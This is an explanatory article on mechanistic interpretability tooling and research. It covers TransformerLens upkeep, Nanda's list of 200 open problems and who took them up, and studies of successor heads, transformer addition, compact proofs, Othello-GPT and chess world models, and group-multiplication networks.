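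A contributor who adds an architecture now has to run a set of tests. The tests compare the model's output with Hugging Face's, then check that the hooks work, that weight processing introduces no errors and that the model generates sensible text. If the outputs differ, the contributor compares the two versions stage by stage, from the embeddings through each layer to the logits, to find where they first diverge.

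Tiny differences are normal because computers round numbers. TransformerLens' *Debugging Numerical Divergence* gives 0.00005 as the usual upper limit at standard 32-bit precision and treats differences of 0.0001 or more as suspicious. It also suggests repeating the calculation with 64-bit numbers, which shrinks a rounding error by about eight orders of magnitude but leaves an error caused by a bug the same size.

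Adapters can have bugs too. A code change mirrored on GitCode, a code-hosting site, fixed one in the part that reconstructs the attention calculation for certain models. The adapter read a setting for how the model encodes token positions but never applied it, causing differences of about 0.005, 50 times the level considered suspicious. The contributor checked the fix on a tiny model with random parameters. The full model, GLM-4.7-Flash, has more than 30 billion parameters and was listed as unverified because testing it needs larger hardware.

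The note on this change lists Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, as a co-author. Larson had announced in April that he was building a tool that would have Claude write a first version of each new adapter. The tool would help the library keep up with new models, but it also makes the comparison with the originals more important, since contributors may understand less of the code they submit.

### Who maintains it, and who pays

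Jonah Larson, a software engineer and former colleague of Meyer's, began contributing in autumn 2025 and became the primary maintainer in February 2026, when Meyer needed to step back. Neither he nor Meyer came from interpretability research. Their backgrounds suit the work, which is mostly ordinary software engineering, but they depend on users to tell them what experiments require. Meyer spoke to about a dozen users in his first weeks, and Larson planned a permanent survey.

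The money has come at least partly from small charitable grants. In 2025 Meyer posted a request, *TransformerLens Bridge Funding*, on Manifund, a website where donors fund individual projects. He asked for $10,000 to pay himself for two months and $3,000 for Fabian, a contributor he was mentoring. A total of $30,000 would have paid him to manage the library for the rest of the year.

Nanda had suggested that Meyer apply. Manifund's records show that Nanda gave the project $13,000, exactly enough for the first two months, from a budget that donors let him distribute. He was no longer involved in the library by then, but he declared a conflict of interest because he had created it and several of his own projects would benefit from the work. He said he had no financial stake in it. Meyer later reported that full-time development had funding until the end of 2025, but did not say who provided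 it. Larson did not mention funding in his announcement of version 3.

These sums are small for software with so many users. One supporter of the request counted more than 500 public GitHub repositories that relied on the library, including some from Meta researchers and Redwood Research. McDougall, who had built ARENA's tutorials on TransformerLens, called the upkeep of such libraries "a neglected and difficult task".

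## The list of 200 concrete open problems

TransformerLens made experiments quick to run, but newcomers still had to decide which ones were worth running. To help them choose, Nanda began publishing *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a series of forum posts, in December 2022. The series has an introduction, a guide to basic skills, and nine posts that each cover one category of problems. The counts in this table come from a public copy of the list.

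| Category | Problems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Toy language models | 23 | Work out what one neuron does in a one-layer model |
| Circuits in the wild | 38 | Explain how a model continues "1 2 3 4" |
| Algorithmic problems | 33 | Explain how a small model adds five-digit numbers |
| Polysemanticity and superposition | 45 | Find out whether a language model reserves dimensions for token positions |
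| Training dynamics | 38 | Explain why a model learns addition in a separate step for each digit |
| Techniques, tooling and automation | 59 | Find cases where activation patching misleads |
| Image models | 18 | Set the parameters of a curve detector by hand |
| Reinforcement learning | 22 | Explain why an agent pursues the wrong goal in a new environment |
| Learned features in language models | 63 | Find neurons that distinguish the meanings of "bat" |

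"In the wild" means in real language models such as GPT-2 Small. A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things. In superposition, a model stores more features than it has dimensions.

The list has 339 entries, well above the 200 in its title. Some entries are steps in a single project. For example, problem 6.49 is to build a tool that compares two models, and the next four are ways to use it.

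Nanda graded the problems from A to D. He expected a beginner with some preparation to finish an A problem in a few days to two weeks. B problems also suit beginners but take at least several weeks. C problems are harder or vaguer and could fill an internship of two to three months, so he advised people just starting out to avoid them. D problems are ambitious ideas that still need a lot of planning. Some problems have a range, such as B–C, because they have an easy and a hard version. He called all the grades rough guesses, especially the time estimates.

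In each post he explained why the area interested him, warned of common mistakes and linked to useful papers and code before listing the problems. He starred the ones he found most exciting. He told beginners that getting stuck is normal, and that a failed project is still a success if they learn a lot from it.

### Two public trackers

In March 2023 Jay Bailey, a reader of the series, put the problems into the *200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability Spreadsheet*. He wanted to see them all in one place and sort them by difficulty. He also hoped to help people find collaborators and avoid repeating each other's work.

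One column is for finished work, such as a post or a paper. Another is for drafts and for people who want to try a problem but have nothing to show yet. Bailey asked these people to add a date, since a claim from two years ago means much less than one from yesterday. Anyone can submit an entry as a comment for him to approve.

A contributor called Kunvar made a copy on Coda, a website for shared documents. The copy has filters and an extra column for people who want help. The two trackers later diverged. In November 2023, one person signed up in the spreadsheet for problem 3.11, training a model on several algorithmic tasks. In January 2024, another person signed up for the same problem on Coda. Each name appears in only one tracker, so the second person may never have found out about the first.

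### Which problems people chose

By September 2025 the first 98 problems in the spreadsheet, from 1.1 to 4.4, had these entries:

| Category | Problems | Linked work | Claim only | No entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy language models | 23 | 0 | 1 | 22 |
| Circuits in the wild | 38 | 6 | 5 | 27 |
| Algorithmic problems | 33 | 11 | 1 | 20 |
| Superposition (4.1 to 4.4 only) | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 98 | 19 | 8 | 70 |

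The table leaves out one algorithmic problem, 3.21, because its entry links to code without making clear whether the work is finished.

Beginners largely followed Nanda's grades. Of the 13 problems with a plain A, 11 have an entry of some kind, compared with 17 of the other 85. Six of the seven beginner algorithmic tasks (3.1 to 3.7) have an entry; the exception is predicting sequences in which each number depends on the previous two. None of the 23 problems on toy language models has a plain A, which may be one reason people avoided them.

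Difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because five of the ten "harder" algorithmic problems also have linked work. An algorithmic task has a known right answer, so a researcher can list in advance what any correct method must do. Nanda considered these problems easier for that reason, but also less useful. More than half of the 23 problems on toy language models concern neurons or MLPs, which researchers understood poorly. He had hoped that small language models would yield more discoveries like induction heads, but the spreadsheet has no finished work on any of the 23.

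These counts are only a rough guide to what people did. Reporting is voluntary, so a blank row doesn't mean nobody tried the problem. The forum post *Understand IOI in GPT-Neo* shares its title with problem 2.22, but that row is blank. Other work is counted twice, such as the explanation of addition that appears under both 2.37 and 3.8.

Linked work is not always a solution. One entry for problem 3.4 is described as a "partial solution" and links to a folder in a personal Dropbox account, which other people probably can't open. In row 3.3, links to work on a different problem have replaced the original question, which is still available on Coda. Without that row, the algorithmic category would have ten problems with linked work.

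Manifold's *By 2025, percent of 200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability solved?* (2023) was a play-money prediction market. When it opened in July 2023, 12 problems had existing work. Traders at one point expected the share solved to reach 23%. The final count on 1 January 2025 was 29, an increase of about one problem per month. One of the 29, on cases where the logit lens fails in GPT-Neo, appeared only on Coda.

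The market settled at 14%, which is 29 divided by 200, rounded down. Dividing 29 by the 339 rows on Coda instead gives about 9%. The rules counted every problem with existing work, however incomplete, despite the word "solved" in the title.

### Continuing a sequence

Problem 2.2 is to explain how a model continues common sequences, such as by following "Monday, Tuesday" with "Wednesday". The spreadsheet links to a hackathon project, a forum post about GPT-2 Small and a paper that continued the work. On Coda, someone who had studied the problem at a hackathon reported that one attention head produced the next item in several kinds of sequence. They called the work "rushed and crude".

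In the paper, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, described heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "1" into "2". They looked for them by passing one token through a few parts of the model and skipping the rest:

logits = W_U · W_OV · MLP₀(W_E t)

Here W_E t is the embedding of token t, MLP₀ is the MLP in the first layer, W_OV is the head's matrix product W_O W_V, and W_U is the unembedding matrix. For "Monday", the head passes if "Tuesday" gets a higher logit than any other day. A successor head is one that passes for more than half of the tokens in eight sets, including the numbers up to 200, days, months and letters. The test can be run without text because it assumes that the head attends only to the token being tested.

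Gould and colleagues found successor heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. This is good evidence that a component found in a small model can also exist in larger ones, as induction heads do.

They then studied the strongest successor head in a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters. They suspected that the model represents "February" as the sum of two vectors, one for "second" and one for "month". To test this, they trained two linear maps to separate the vectors, then combined the position from one token with the type of sequence from another. The result decoded to the right token for every pair held back from training.

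The maps also worked for Roman numerals, which were not in the training data, except that the model treated I, V and X as the 9th, 22nd and 24th letters of the alphabet. But when the successor head processed the combined vectors, it did not always produce the right next item. Gould and colleagues think the position map may capture slightly more than the position.

Next they trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of the first MLP. For each number, they found the feature whose removal most reduced the probability of the next number. Numbers with the same last digit often shared this feature. On average, 58.5% of the numbers with a given last digit shared the most common feature for that digit.

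The sparse autoencoder might have created this pattern itself, so they also trained a probe to predict the last digit from number tokens. The probe was correct on 94 of 102 tokens outside its training data, such as months and number words.

Replacing the digit feature for 5 with the one for 7 in the representation of "fifth" made the head favour "eighth". When the new digit was larger than the old one, such edits worked in 89% of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and 53% for months. They worked much less well when the new digit was smaller, because the head favours numbers above its input, and they failed for days and letters. The digit features therefore explain only part of what the head does.

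On ordinary text, the same head also completes acronyms, such as "AP" after "access points (". About 38% of the head's improvement to prediction came from continuing sequences. In another experiment, Gould and colleagues found that successor heads are necessary for continuing numbered lists. That is very close to problem 2.3, whose row in the spreadsheet is blank.

### Adding five-digit numbers

Problem 3.8 is to explain how a small model adds or subtracts five-digit numbers. Nanda had noticed that such a model learns each digit of the answer in a separate step. He wanted to know whether its method resembled the one he had found for modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. That method uses Fourier transforms, which represent numbers as combinations of waves.

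People add from right to left because each column may carry a 1 into the next. A transformer writes its answer from left to right, so it has to produce the first digit before the later ones. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, trained a one-layer model with three attention heads on 1.8 million of the 10 billion possible questions. Their pseudocode for the middle digits of the answer amounts to this formula:

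answerᵢ = (sᵢ + cᵢ₋₁ + nᵢ₋₁ · cᵢ₋₂) mod 10

Here sᵢ is the sum of the two digits in column i, counting from the right. For each column, c is 1 if the digits add up to 10 or more, and n is 1 if they add up to exactly 9. Both are 0 otherwise. "Mod 10" keeps only the last digit. The final term handles a carry that passes through a column whose digits add up to 9.

The formula looks back only two columns, so it fails when a carry has to pass through two columns of 9. It gives the right answer for 45 + 55 but not for 445 + 555:

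| | Thousands | Hundreds | Tens | Units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the two digits | 0 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| Answer from the formula | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct answer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model had the same weakness. Quirke and Barez report low loss, meaning good predictions, on questions like 45 + 55 and high loss on questions like 445 + 555, even though they had added more examples of long carries to the training data. Questions with a column that adds up to 9 have the lowest average loss in one of their tables, which seems to contradict this, but the table doesn't separate long carries from short ones. They also consider these averages uninformative because the types of question differ so much in frequency.

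They tested their account with TransformerLens. Replacing the third head's output with its average raised the loss on sums without carries from 0.05 to 3.7. Doing the same to either other head raised it only to 0.08. This fits their claim that the third head supplies the sum of the two digits and the others supply information about carries. Switching off all three heads at one token position mainly affected one digit of the answer, which suggests that the model works out one digit per position.

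The role of the MLP is less certain. According to Quirke and Barez, the heads provide two, three and ten possible values, and the MLP has memorised the right digit for each of the 60 combinations. They did not test this or work out how the model calculates the first two digits. Nothing in their account resembles the Fourier method, so the answer to Nanda's question seems to be no, at least for this model.

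Each experiment in this project took only a few minutes on one graphics processor in an online notebook. Quirke and Barez thank the organiser of an interpretability hackathon, and Apart Lab supported their work. They trained a second model with a different random seed and answer format, and found that it had the same strengths and weaknesses. They named subtraction as the natural next step, and *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) addressed it.

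### From the maximum of a list to compact proofs

The closest problem to finding the maximum of a list is 3.5, on the minimum or maximum of two integers. An entry from July 2023 mentions work on the maximum of a list and on formalising it in Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The links ended up in row 3.3 and include a Coq file in one of Jason Gross's GitHub repositories.

A year later, *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) used an explanation of a model to prove how accurate the model must be. The project had begun with an experiment on finding the larger of two numbers. The paper's main text doesn't mention Nanda's list, so the evidence for the connection comes from the spreadsheet entries.

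Researchers trained 151 models, each with a different random seed, to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each model had one layer with one attention head and no MLP. The average accuracy was 99.92%.

The models attend more to larger numbers and copy what they attend to. Each increase of 1 multiplies the attention weight by about 3.4 before the weights are scaled to sum to 1. The head therefore gives the 20 more than 99% of its attention when the input is 20, 15, 15, 15, but only about 53% when the input is 20, 19, 19, 19, which leaves a much smaller margin for error.

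The simplest way to prove the model's accuracy is to run it on all 16.8 million possible inputs. This gives the exact figure, but larger models have too many possible inputs to test this way. Gross and colleagues used their explanation of the model to find shorter proofs. They measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations needed to carry it out.

| Proof | Average guaranteed accuracy | Approximate number of operations |
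|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Cubic | 95.31% | 34 million |
| Sub-cubic | 70.2% | 2 million |
| Sub-cubic, without averaging | 34.9% | 2 million |

The cubic proof checks only inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. Gross and colleagues proved that if a model of this type is correct on all such inputs made from a given list, it is also correct on the list itself. The number of cases therefore grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of its fourth power.

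The sub-cubic proof saves more work by grouping numbers that are well below the largest and receive little attention. It assumes each group contributes whatever would most reduce the model's performance. To limit the effect of such assumptions, the averaging step splits some quantities into an average and a small remainder, and assumes the worst case only for the remainder.

This is a stricter test than the averages Wang and colleagues used for the indirect-object circuit, because a proof has to allow for the most damaging values the unexplained parts could take. The guaranteed accuracy holds across every possible input but can be far below the model's real accuracy, as the 70.2% shows.

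Gross and colleagues tried 102 kinds of proof. Shorter proofs relied on more of the explanation and usually gave weaker guarantees. Among proofs that simplified the attention calculation in the same way, the guarantee was stronger for models that the simplification fitted better. The guarantee can therefore serve as a score for an explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a way to assess any explanation of a model's mechanism, and cites two later papers on the approach.

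Small errors are the main obstacle to using this proof method on larger models. When Gross and colleagues simplified several matrices separately, each error was small, but the proof had to allow for the errors combining in the worst possible way. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude too high, which made the guarantee worthless. They suggest estimating the typical error instead, which would give up the certainty of a proof. They also acknowledge that their proofs led to no fundamentally new insights about the models, which had neither MLPs nor LayerNorm.

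These three papers don't show that a public list alone can lead a stranger to a published result. Several people whom Nanda thanks for feedback in his introduction later took part in the projects. Arthur Conmy led the work on successor heads, and Euan Ong contributed to both that paper and the one on compact proofs, which Lawrence Chan helped to write. Esben Kran organised the hackathon that Quirke and Barez mention. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research organisation, funded the work on compact proofs.

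### Nanda's notice of July 2024

Nanda withdrew his recommendation in a notice dated 19 July 2024. He called the list fairly out of date but hoped it would still be of historical use. It left out sparse autoencoders, which he considered one of the more interesting areas of the field. He hoped to write a second version one day.

The gap matters most for the largest category, learned features in language models. Most of its 63 problems concern individual neurons, and several refer to Neuroscope, Nanda's website of texts that strongly activate each neuron. Sparse autoencoders let researchers study features instead. Gould and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to study one of the list's problems, so the new method didn't make the whole list obsolete. There are also newer lists, including the one by Sharkey and colleagues.

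People continued to sign up after the notice. Five of the dated claims in the first 98 rows of the spreadsheet came after it. One, from April 2025, is for five-digit addition and subtraction, and its row already linked to Quirke's explanation of addition from 18 months earlier.

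## Othello-GPT, a result revised in public

Othello-GPT is a small transformer that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) used it to test whether a network trained only to continue sequences also represents what the sequences describe. They found a representation of the board and concluded that it "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way". Five months later, Nanda showed that a linear probe could read it.

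### The original experiment

Othello players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must enclose a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's own, and the enclosed discs then change colour. A disc can change colour several times during a game, so a player needs to know the discs' current colours to tell whether a move is legal.

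Othello-GPT has eight layers and a residual stream of 512 numbers. Its 60 tokens stand for the squares that players can fill, since the game starts with four discs in the centre. Li and colleagues gave it lists of moves and nothing about the board or the rules. They trained one version on games from a collection of about 140,000 played by people, and another on 20 million games of random legal moves. The top prediction was an illegal move 5.17% of the time in the first version and 0.01% in the second, compared with 93.29% for an untrained model.

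Memorising games can't explain this. Li and colleagues trained another model on games that left out one of the four possible opening moves, and its error rate was still only 0.02% on sequences that were not in its training data.

They then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. The linear probes multiply the activations by one matrix. The non-linear ones have a hidden layer between two matrices. These are the error rates at the best layer for each model:

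| Probe | Untrained model | Trained on human games | Trained on random games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| Non-linear | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

A powerful enough probe could compute the board state by itself from a record of the moves. The untrained model is a check on this because its activations also preserve some information about the moves. The non-linear probe did little better than the linear one on those activations.

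To test whether the model uses this information, Li and colleagues changed one disc in its representation of the board. They adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the probe's output matched the altered board, and repeated this in each later layer. For an altered board with ten legal moves, for example, they compared those moves with the model's ten most likely moves and counted both the illegal moves included and the legal ones missed, so a single wrong move counts as two errors.

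Over 1,000 positions, the model averaged 0.12 errors with its activations edited, compared with 2.68 without the edits. On 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, it averaged 0.06, compared with 2.59. The model can't have memorised the right moves for impossible boards, so this is strong evidence that it works out its moves from the representation.

### "Mine" and "yours"

In March 2023 Nanda posted a reanalysis, *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, with a notebook and code. He had been suspicious of the original methods because they seemed too powerful. Much of mechanistic interpretability relies on features being directions, and a model that represented the board some other way would have been bad news for the field.

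His clue came from neurons that were active on every other move. One neuron in layer 5 responded to a white disc on D1 and a black disc on E2 when Black was to play, and to the opposite colours when White was to play. Othello-GPT predicts both players' moves, so it can use the same calculation for each if it records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move instead of recording the disc's colour.

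Suppose Black opens with C5 and White replies with E6. The disc on C5 stays black throughout. The last column shows an illustrative value along a direction, positive when the disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine") and negative when it belongs to the opponent ("yours").

| After | Next to play | Colour of C5 | Owner of C5 | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black plays C5 | White | Black | Yours | −1 |
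| White plays E6 | Black | Black | Mine | +1 |

A white disc on the same square would give +1 when White is next and −1 when Black is. A value of +1 therefore means black half the time and white half the time, and a linear probe looking for colour finds nothing in it. The colour depends on a product:

colour = turn × owner

Here *turn* is +1 if Black plays next and −1 if White does, *owner* is the value in the table, and the result is +1 for black and −1 for white. A linear probe can't multiply two features, but a probe with a hidden layer can. Nanda suspected that the original non-linear probe had learned to multiply them.

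He trained separate linear probes for Black's turns and White's turns, and both were highly accurate. A probe trained on one player's turns also worked fairly well on the other's once he swapped the labels. He could then edit the model's representation of the board by reversing the sign of one coordinate in the residual stream. He called these edits the weakest part of his work. He tried only a few, some needed a different layer or a larger change, and the newly legal moves usually got lower logits than moves that had been legal all along.

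According to Nanda, Chris Olah had predicted that the model's underlying representation was linear, while Martin Wattenberg, one of the original researchers, expected it to be truly non-linear. The new result is good evidence for Olah's view, at least in this model, because it confirmed a prediction that could have failed.

The main results took Nanda about 20 hours. He could work this fast because Li and colleagues had released the trained model, the data and their code, so he only had to train the probes. He did it as a personal project and had no part in the original study, but he was not an outsider to the field. He used his own library, TransformerLens, and three of the original researchers commented on his draft.

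### A systematic test

Wattenberg then joined Nanda and Andrew Lee, of the University of Michigan, to write up the result. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), the new linear probe classified 99.6% of squares correctly at its best layer. A linear probe for black and white reached about 75%, and a non-linear one reached 98.7%.

Lee, who ran all the experiments in the paper, replaced Nanda's handful of edits with 1,000 test cases. He changed the residual stream x at each layer by simple addition:

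x′ = x + α · p

Here p is the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" at one square, and α sets the size of the change. Flipping a disc this way left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.723 without intervention. This simpler edit was about as effective as the original gradient method, which left 0.12.

Because the residual stream is a sum, the researchers could also trace which components contribute to a direction. The "empty" direction comes mostly from the attention heads of the first layer, which bring in the past moves, and a square is empty unless it appears among those moves. The probe told empty squares from filled ones 76.8% of the time before these heads and 98.9% just after them.

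The model's board representation doesn't account for every prediction. Nanda and colleagues compared the first layer at which the probe decoded the whole board correctly with the first at which the logits matched the legal moves. From about the middle of the game, the correct moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the full board, increasingly often towards the end. Most empty squares are legal moves late in the game, so a shortcut may be enough to predict them. But editing the board representation still worked in the second half of the game, averaging 0.112 errors, compared with 1.988 without an edit. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the model has more than one circuit for choosing moves.

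In December 2023, Nanda and colleagues published their paper at BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models. By then, *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu, 2023) had cited Nanda's post and reported new linear edits, which indicated that the model begins to use the board about halfway through its layers. *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations* (Baldwin, 2024) also rebuilt the probes and reported near-perfect edits.

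### Many local rules

None of this explained how the model computes who owns each disc. A person would update the board after every move, but a transformer can't start its calculation at one position from the finished board at the previous one. It has to compute the board at all positions in parallel, in only a few layers. In his post, Nanda invited readers to find out how and suggested questions, much as he had in his list of 200 open problems.

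Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, studied the question in the MATS programme, with Nanda as their mentor. They argue that the model combines many rules, each covering a small part of the board. For example, if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are filled, the model shifts B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". This is often right, because a disc on A4 may well have captured its neighbours. When the rule is wrong, later layers usually correct the mistake.

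Lin and colleagues found clearer evidence in how the model gets from the board to the next move. There are 1,036 patterns that make a move legal. For example, a player can move to C0 if it is empty, an opponent's disc is on D1 and the player's own disc is on E2. Lin and colleagues looked for neurons that are active exactly when the board contains at least one of a group of patterns that all allow the same move. They found 610 that did this almost perfectly over 60,000 boards. In layers 4 to 6 alone, such neurons covered 75.2% of the patterns.

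Switching off one of these neurons in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of its move by only 1.5% on average. In the last layer, switching one off raised the probability by 15%, so the neurons there suppress moves. The small effect in the middle layers may reflect redundancy, which the model's training encouraged by randomly dropping some activations.

The post is an interim report, and Lin and colleagues say they can't rule out that the model also has a single compact algorithm. Later work supports part of their account. According to a 2026 paper by Cao, Hindupur and Ba, discussed below, Singh and colleagues automatically matched neurons to logical rules and found that the neurons for enclosing discs were concentrated in layers 5 and 6.

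A commenter on the post doubted that a neater method was possible in a transformer of this size. If the commenter is right, the word "heuristics" makes the model sound worse than it is. The local rules are also consistent with the earlier findings, because the probes and edits show that the model represents the board, while the rules concern how it calculates and uses that representation.

### A chess model trained on human games

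The linear edits had worked only on the model trained on random games. Adam Karvonen, an independent researcher, suspected that there were too few human games. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024), he turned to chess, where he could download 16 million human games, 120 times as many as for Othello.

His models read each game one character at a time, in standard chess notation. The larger one, with 16 layers and 50 million parameters, made legal moves 99.8% of the time. A linear probe with 13 options per square, one for each type and colour of piece and one for empty, correctly identified the contents of a square 99.6% of the time, compared with 74.7% on an untrained model.

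Karvonen then edited the model's activations to delete a piece it was about to move, without changing the text of the game. After the edit, 92% of the model's moves were legal on a board without that piece, compared with 40.5% before. This result is weaker than the Othello one, and the edits also blurred the model's representation of nearby pieces. But it shows that a network can learn a usable representation of the board from human play, which the Othello experiments had left in doubt.

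Human games, unlike random ones, also reflect the players' skill. Karvonen averaged the activations in 2,000 games by strong players, did the same for weak players and subtracted one average from the other. Adding the resulting vector to the model raised the model's win rate against a chess program only from 69.6% to 72.3% in normal games, but from 16.7% to 43.2% in games that opened with 20 random moves. One possible explanation is that the strange positions had led the model to predict the moves of weak players.

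### A test for sparse autoencoders

A researcher who trains a sparse autoencoder on ordinary text has no list of the features it should find, but such a list is easy to write for a board game. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) used such lists to score autoencoders on Othello-GPT and Karvonen's eight-layer chess model. The chess list has 768 entries, one for each type and colour of piece on each square, and the Othello list has 128.

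Their first score, coverage, looks for the single feature that best matches each entry:

coverage = average over entries of maxᵢ F1(feature i, entry)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of a feature's activations that are correct, and recall is the share of relevant cases in which the feature activates. The second score, board reconstruction, uses only features with at least 95% precision and measures how well they together recover the whole board. Karvonen and colleagues chose these features using 1,000 games and tested them on another 1,000.

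The coverage and reconstruction scores can differ a lot. Suppose one feature is active in half of the positions with a white knight on f3, another is active in the other half, and neither is active in any other position. Each has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, so its F1, and the coverage score for this entry, is only 0.67. Reconstruction is perfect for the same entry because it can use both features.

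Karvonen and colleagues trained and released more than 500 autoencoders for each game. They also used the scores to test a new training method, which did about as well as a leading method that needs more computing power.

They acknowledge that the scores depend on what researchers put on the list. Anyone who had looked only for black and white pieces in Othello-GPT would have concluded that it had no linear representation of the board. A low score can mean that the autoencoder is poor or that the list describes the board differently from the model. The same doubt applies to a 2024 forum report by Huben and colleagues, who state in the title that sparse autoencoders found only 9 of 180 board features in OthelloGPT.

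Karvonen and Can Rager worked on both the local rules and the autoencoder test, and David Bau worked on both the original study and the autoencoder test. Released models and a public set of questions made follow-up work easier, but several of the researchers who did that work also had direct contact with Nanda or the original team.

### Is it a world model?

Li and colleagues describe world models as understandable models of the process that produces a sequence. Nanda took their result as proof that next-token training can produce a world model, but not as evidence that large language models usually have one. Representing the board alone takes up about 128 of Othello-GPT's 512 dimensions. That is worthwhile for a model that only predicts legal moves, but a language model might rely on shortcuts that use fewer dimensions.

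Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, claim considerably stronger evidence for the hypothesis than earlier studies. They trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, including GPT-2, Mistral and LLaMA-2. When trained on all the random games, every model had an error rate below 0.1% for the next move, and between 2.8% and 6.2% when it had to produce two moves in a row. They then used linear maps to align one model's activations with another's, after which the similarity between pairs of models ranged from about 69% to 97%.

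The low error rates confirm that many kinds of transformer can learn the task. The alignment is less convincing, because it compares the models with each other and not with the board. For instance, two models could match because both record which squares are filled. Yuan and Søgaard also compared models trained on only 20,000 games. On random games, their top predictions were illegal between 27% and 38% of the time, so the alignment can't come from having learned the rules accurately.

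The most direct challenge to the world-model reading concerns the version trained on human games. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) summarises experiments in which Vafa and colleagues gave this model different move sequences that lead to the same board. The model sometimes accepted a next move after one sequence but rejected the same move after another. When they replaced even a small share of its moves with other legal ones, most of the games it produced became invalid. The version trained on random games did not fail in this way. The world-model reading is therefore much better supported for that version, which was also trained on far more data and had much lower probe errors.

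Cao and colleagues tested how closely the random-games version follows the rules. The probability it gave to illegal moves rose during the game and reached 7.1% by move 58. This is compatible with the original error rate of 0.01% because that rate counted only the top prediction. Linear probes also separated legal moves from illegal ones and distinguished three ways of breaking the rules: playing on a filled square, enclosing no discs, and making a move that only the opponent could make.

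Cao and colleagues then tried to detect illegal moves without training a probe, by measuring how far the activations shift from one move to the next. Given one illegal and one legal move, this method scored the illegal one higher about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With the best of eight types of sparse autoencoder, the figure rose to about 75%. These results are correlations, and the researchers leave open whether changing the activations could make the model break a particular rule.

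## Two explanations of how a network multiplies group elements

Researchers had disagreed about how a network represents the Othello board. A later dispute concerned how a much smaller network multiplies elements of a mathematical group. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) concluded in *A Toy Model of Universality* that the network multiplies matrices. Ten months later, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied the same kind of network in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and described a different method. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) then argued in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* that each account captured part of a single mechanism.

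### The task

A group is a set with an associative rule for combining any two elements into a third. One element, the identity, changes nothing, and every element has an inverse that undoes it. The six ways of rearranging three objects form a group. Suppose *b* swaps the first and last objects and *a* swaps the first two. The product *ab* means doing *b* first and then *a*, so ABC becomes CBA and then BCA. Doing *a* first gives CAB instead, so the order matters.

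All three studies focused on the permutations of five objects, a group called S5. It has 120 elements and therefore 14,400 ordered pairs. The network receives each permutation only as an arbitrary label and must predict the product of two of them. It trains on 40% of the pairs, which it soon memorises. Much later it learns to predict the products of the remaining pairs, a delayed improvement known as grokking.

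The network has one hidden layer, usually with 128 neurons. Leaving out a constant that some versions add, its score for a possible answer *c* is

logit(c) = Σᵢ uᵢ(c) · ReLU[lᵢ(a) + rᵢ(b)]

Each neuron *i* assigns one number to *a* and another to *b*, and adds them. The ReLU function replaces negative sums with zero, and uᵢ(c) determines how much the result raises or lowers the score of *c*. The puzzle is how the network can find the product of *a* and *b* when it combines their numbers only by adding them.

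### Matrices and traces

A representation assigns a matrix ρ(a) to each element *a* so that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). For the permutations *a* and *b* above, with matrices written row by row, this gives

(0 1 0; 1 0 0; 0 0 1) × (0 0 1; 0 1 0; 1 0 0) = (0 1 0; 0 0 1; 1 0 0)

The matrix on the right turns (A, B, C) into (B, C, A), as it should.

According to Chughtai and colleagues, the network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them in its neurons and gives each possible answer the score

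score(c) = tr(ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹))

Here c⁻¹ is the inverse of *c*, and the trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For these matrices, the trace counts the objects that a permutation leaves in place, so it is highest for the identity. abc⁻¹ is the identity only when *c* is the right answer, so the right answer scores highest. In the example, BCA scores 3, ACB, BAC and CBA each score 1, and the other two arrangements score 0.

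The networks use irreducible representations, which do not contain any smaller ones. The 3 × 3 matrices above are reducible because they all leave the vector (1, 1, 1) unchanged. Removing that direction leaves 2 × 2 matrices. The same step for S5 gives the 4 × 4 matrices of its "standard" representation. The "sign" representation has a single number for each permutation, +1 if the permutation takes an even number of swaps and −1 if it takes an odd number.

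The method generalises Nanda's earlier explanation of modular addition, where the matrices are rotations and multiplying two of them adds their angles. Chughtai and colleagues say the project began with a conversation at a party, and they credit one participant, Sam Marks, with the core idea.

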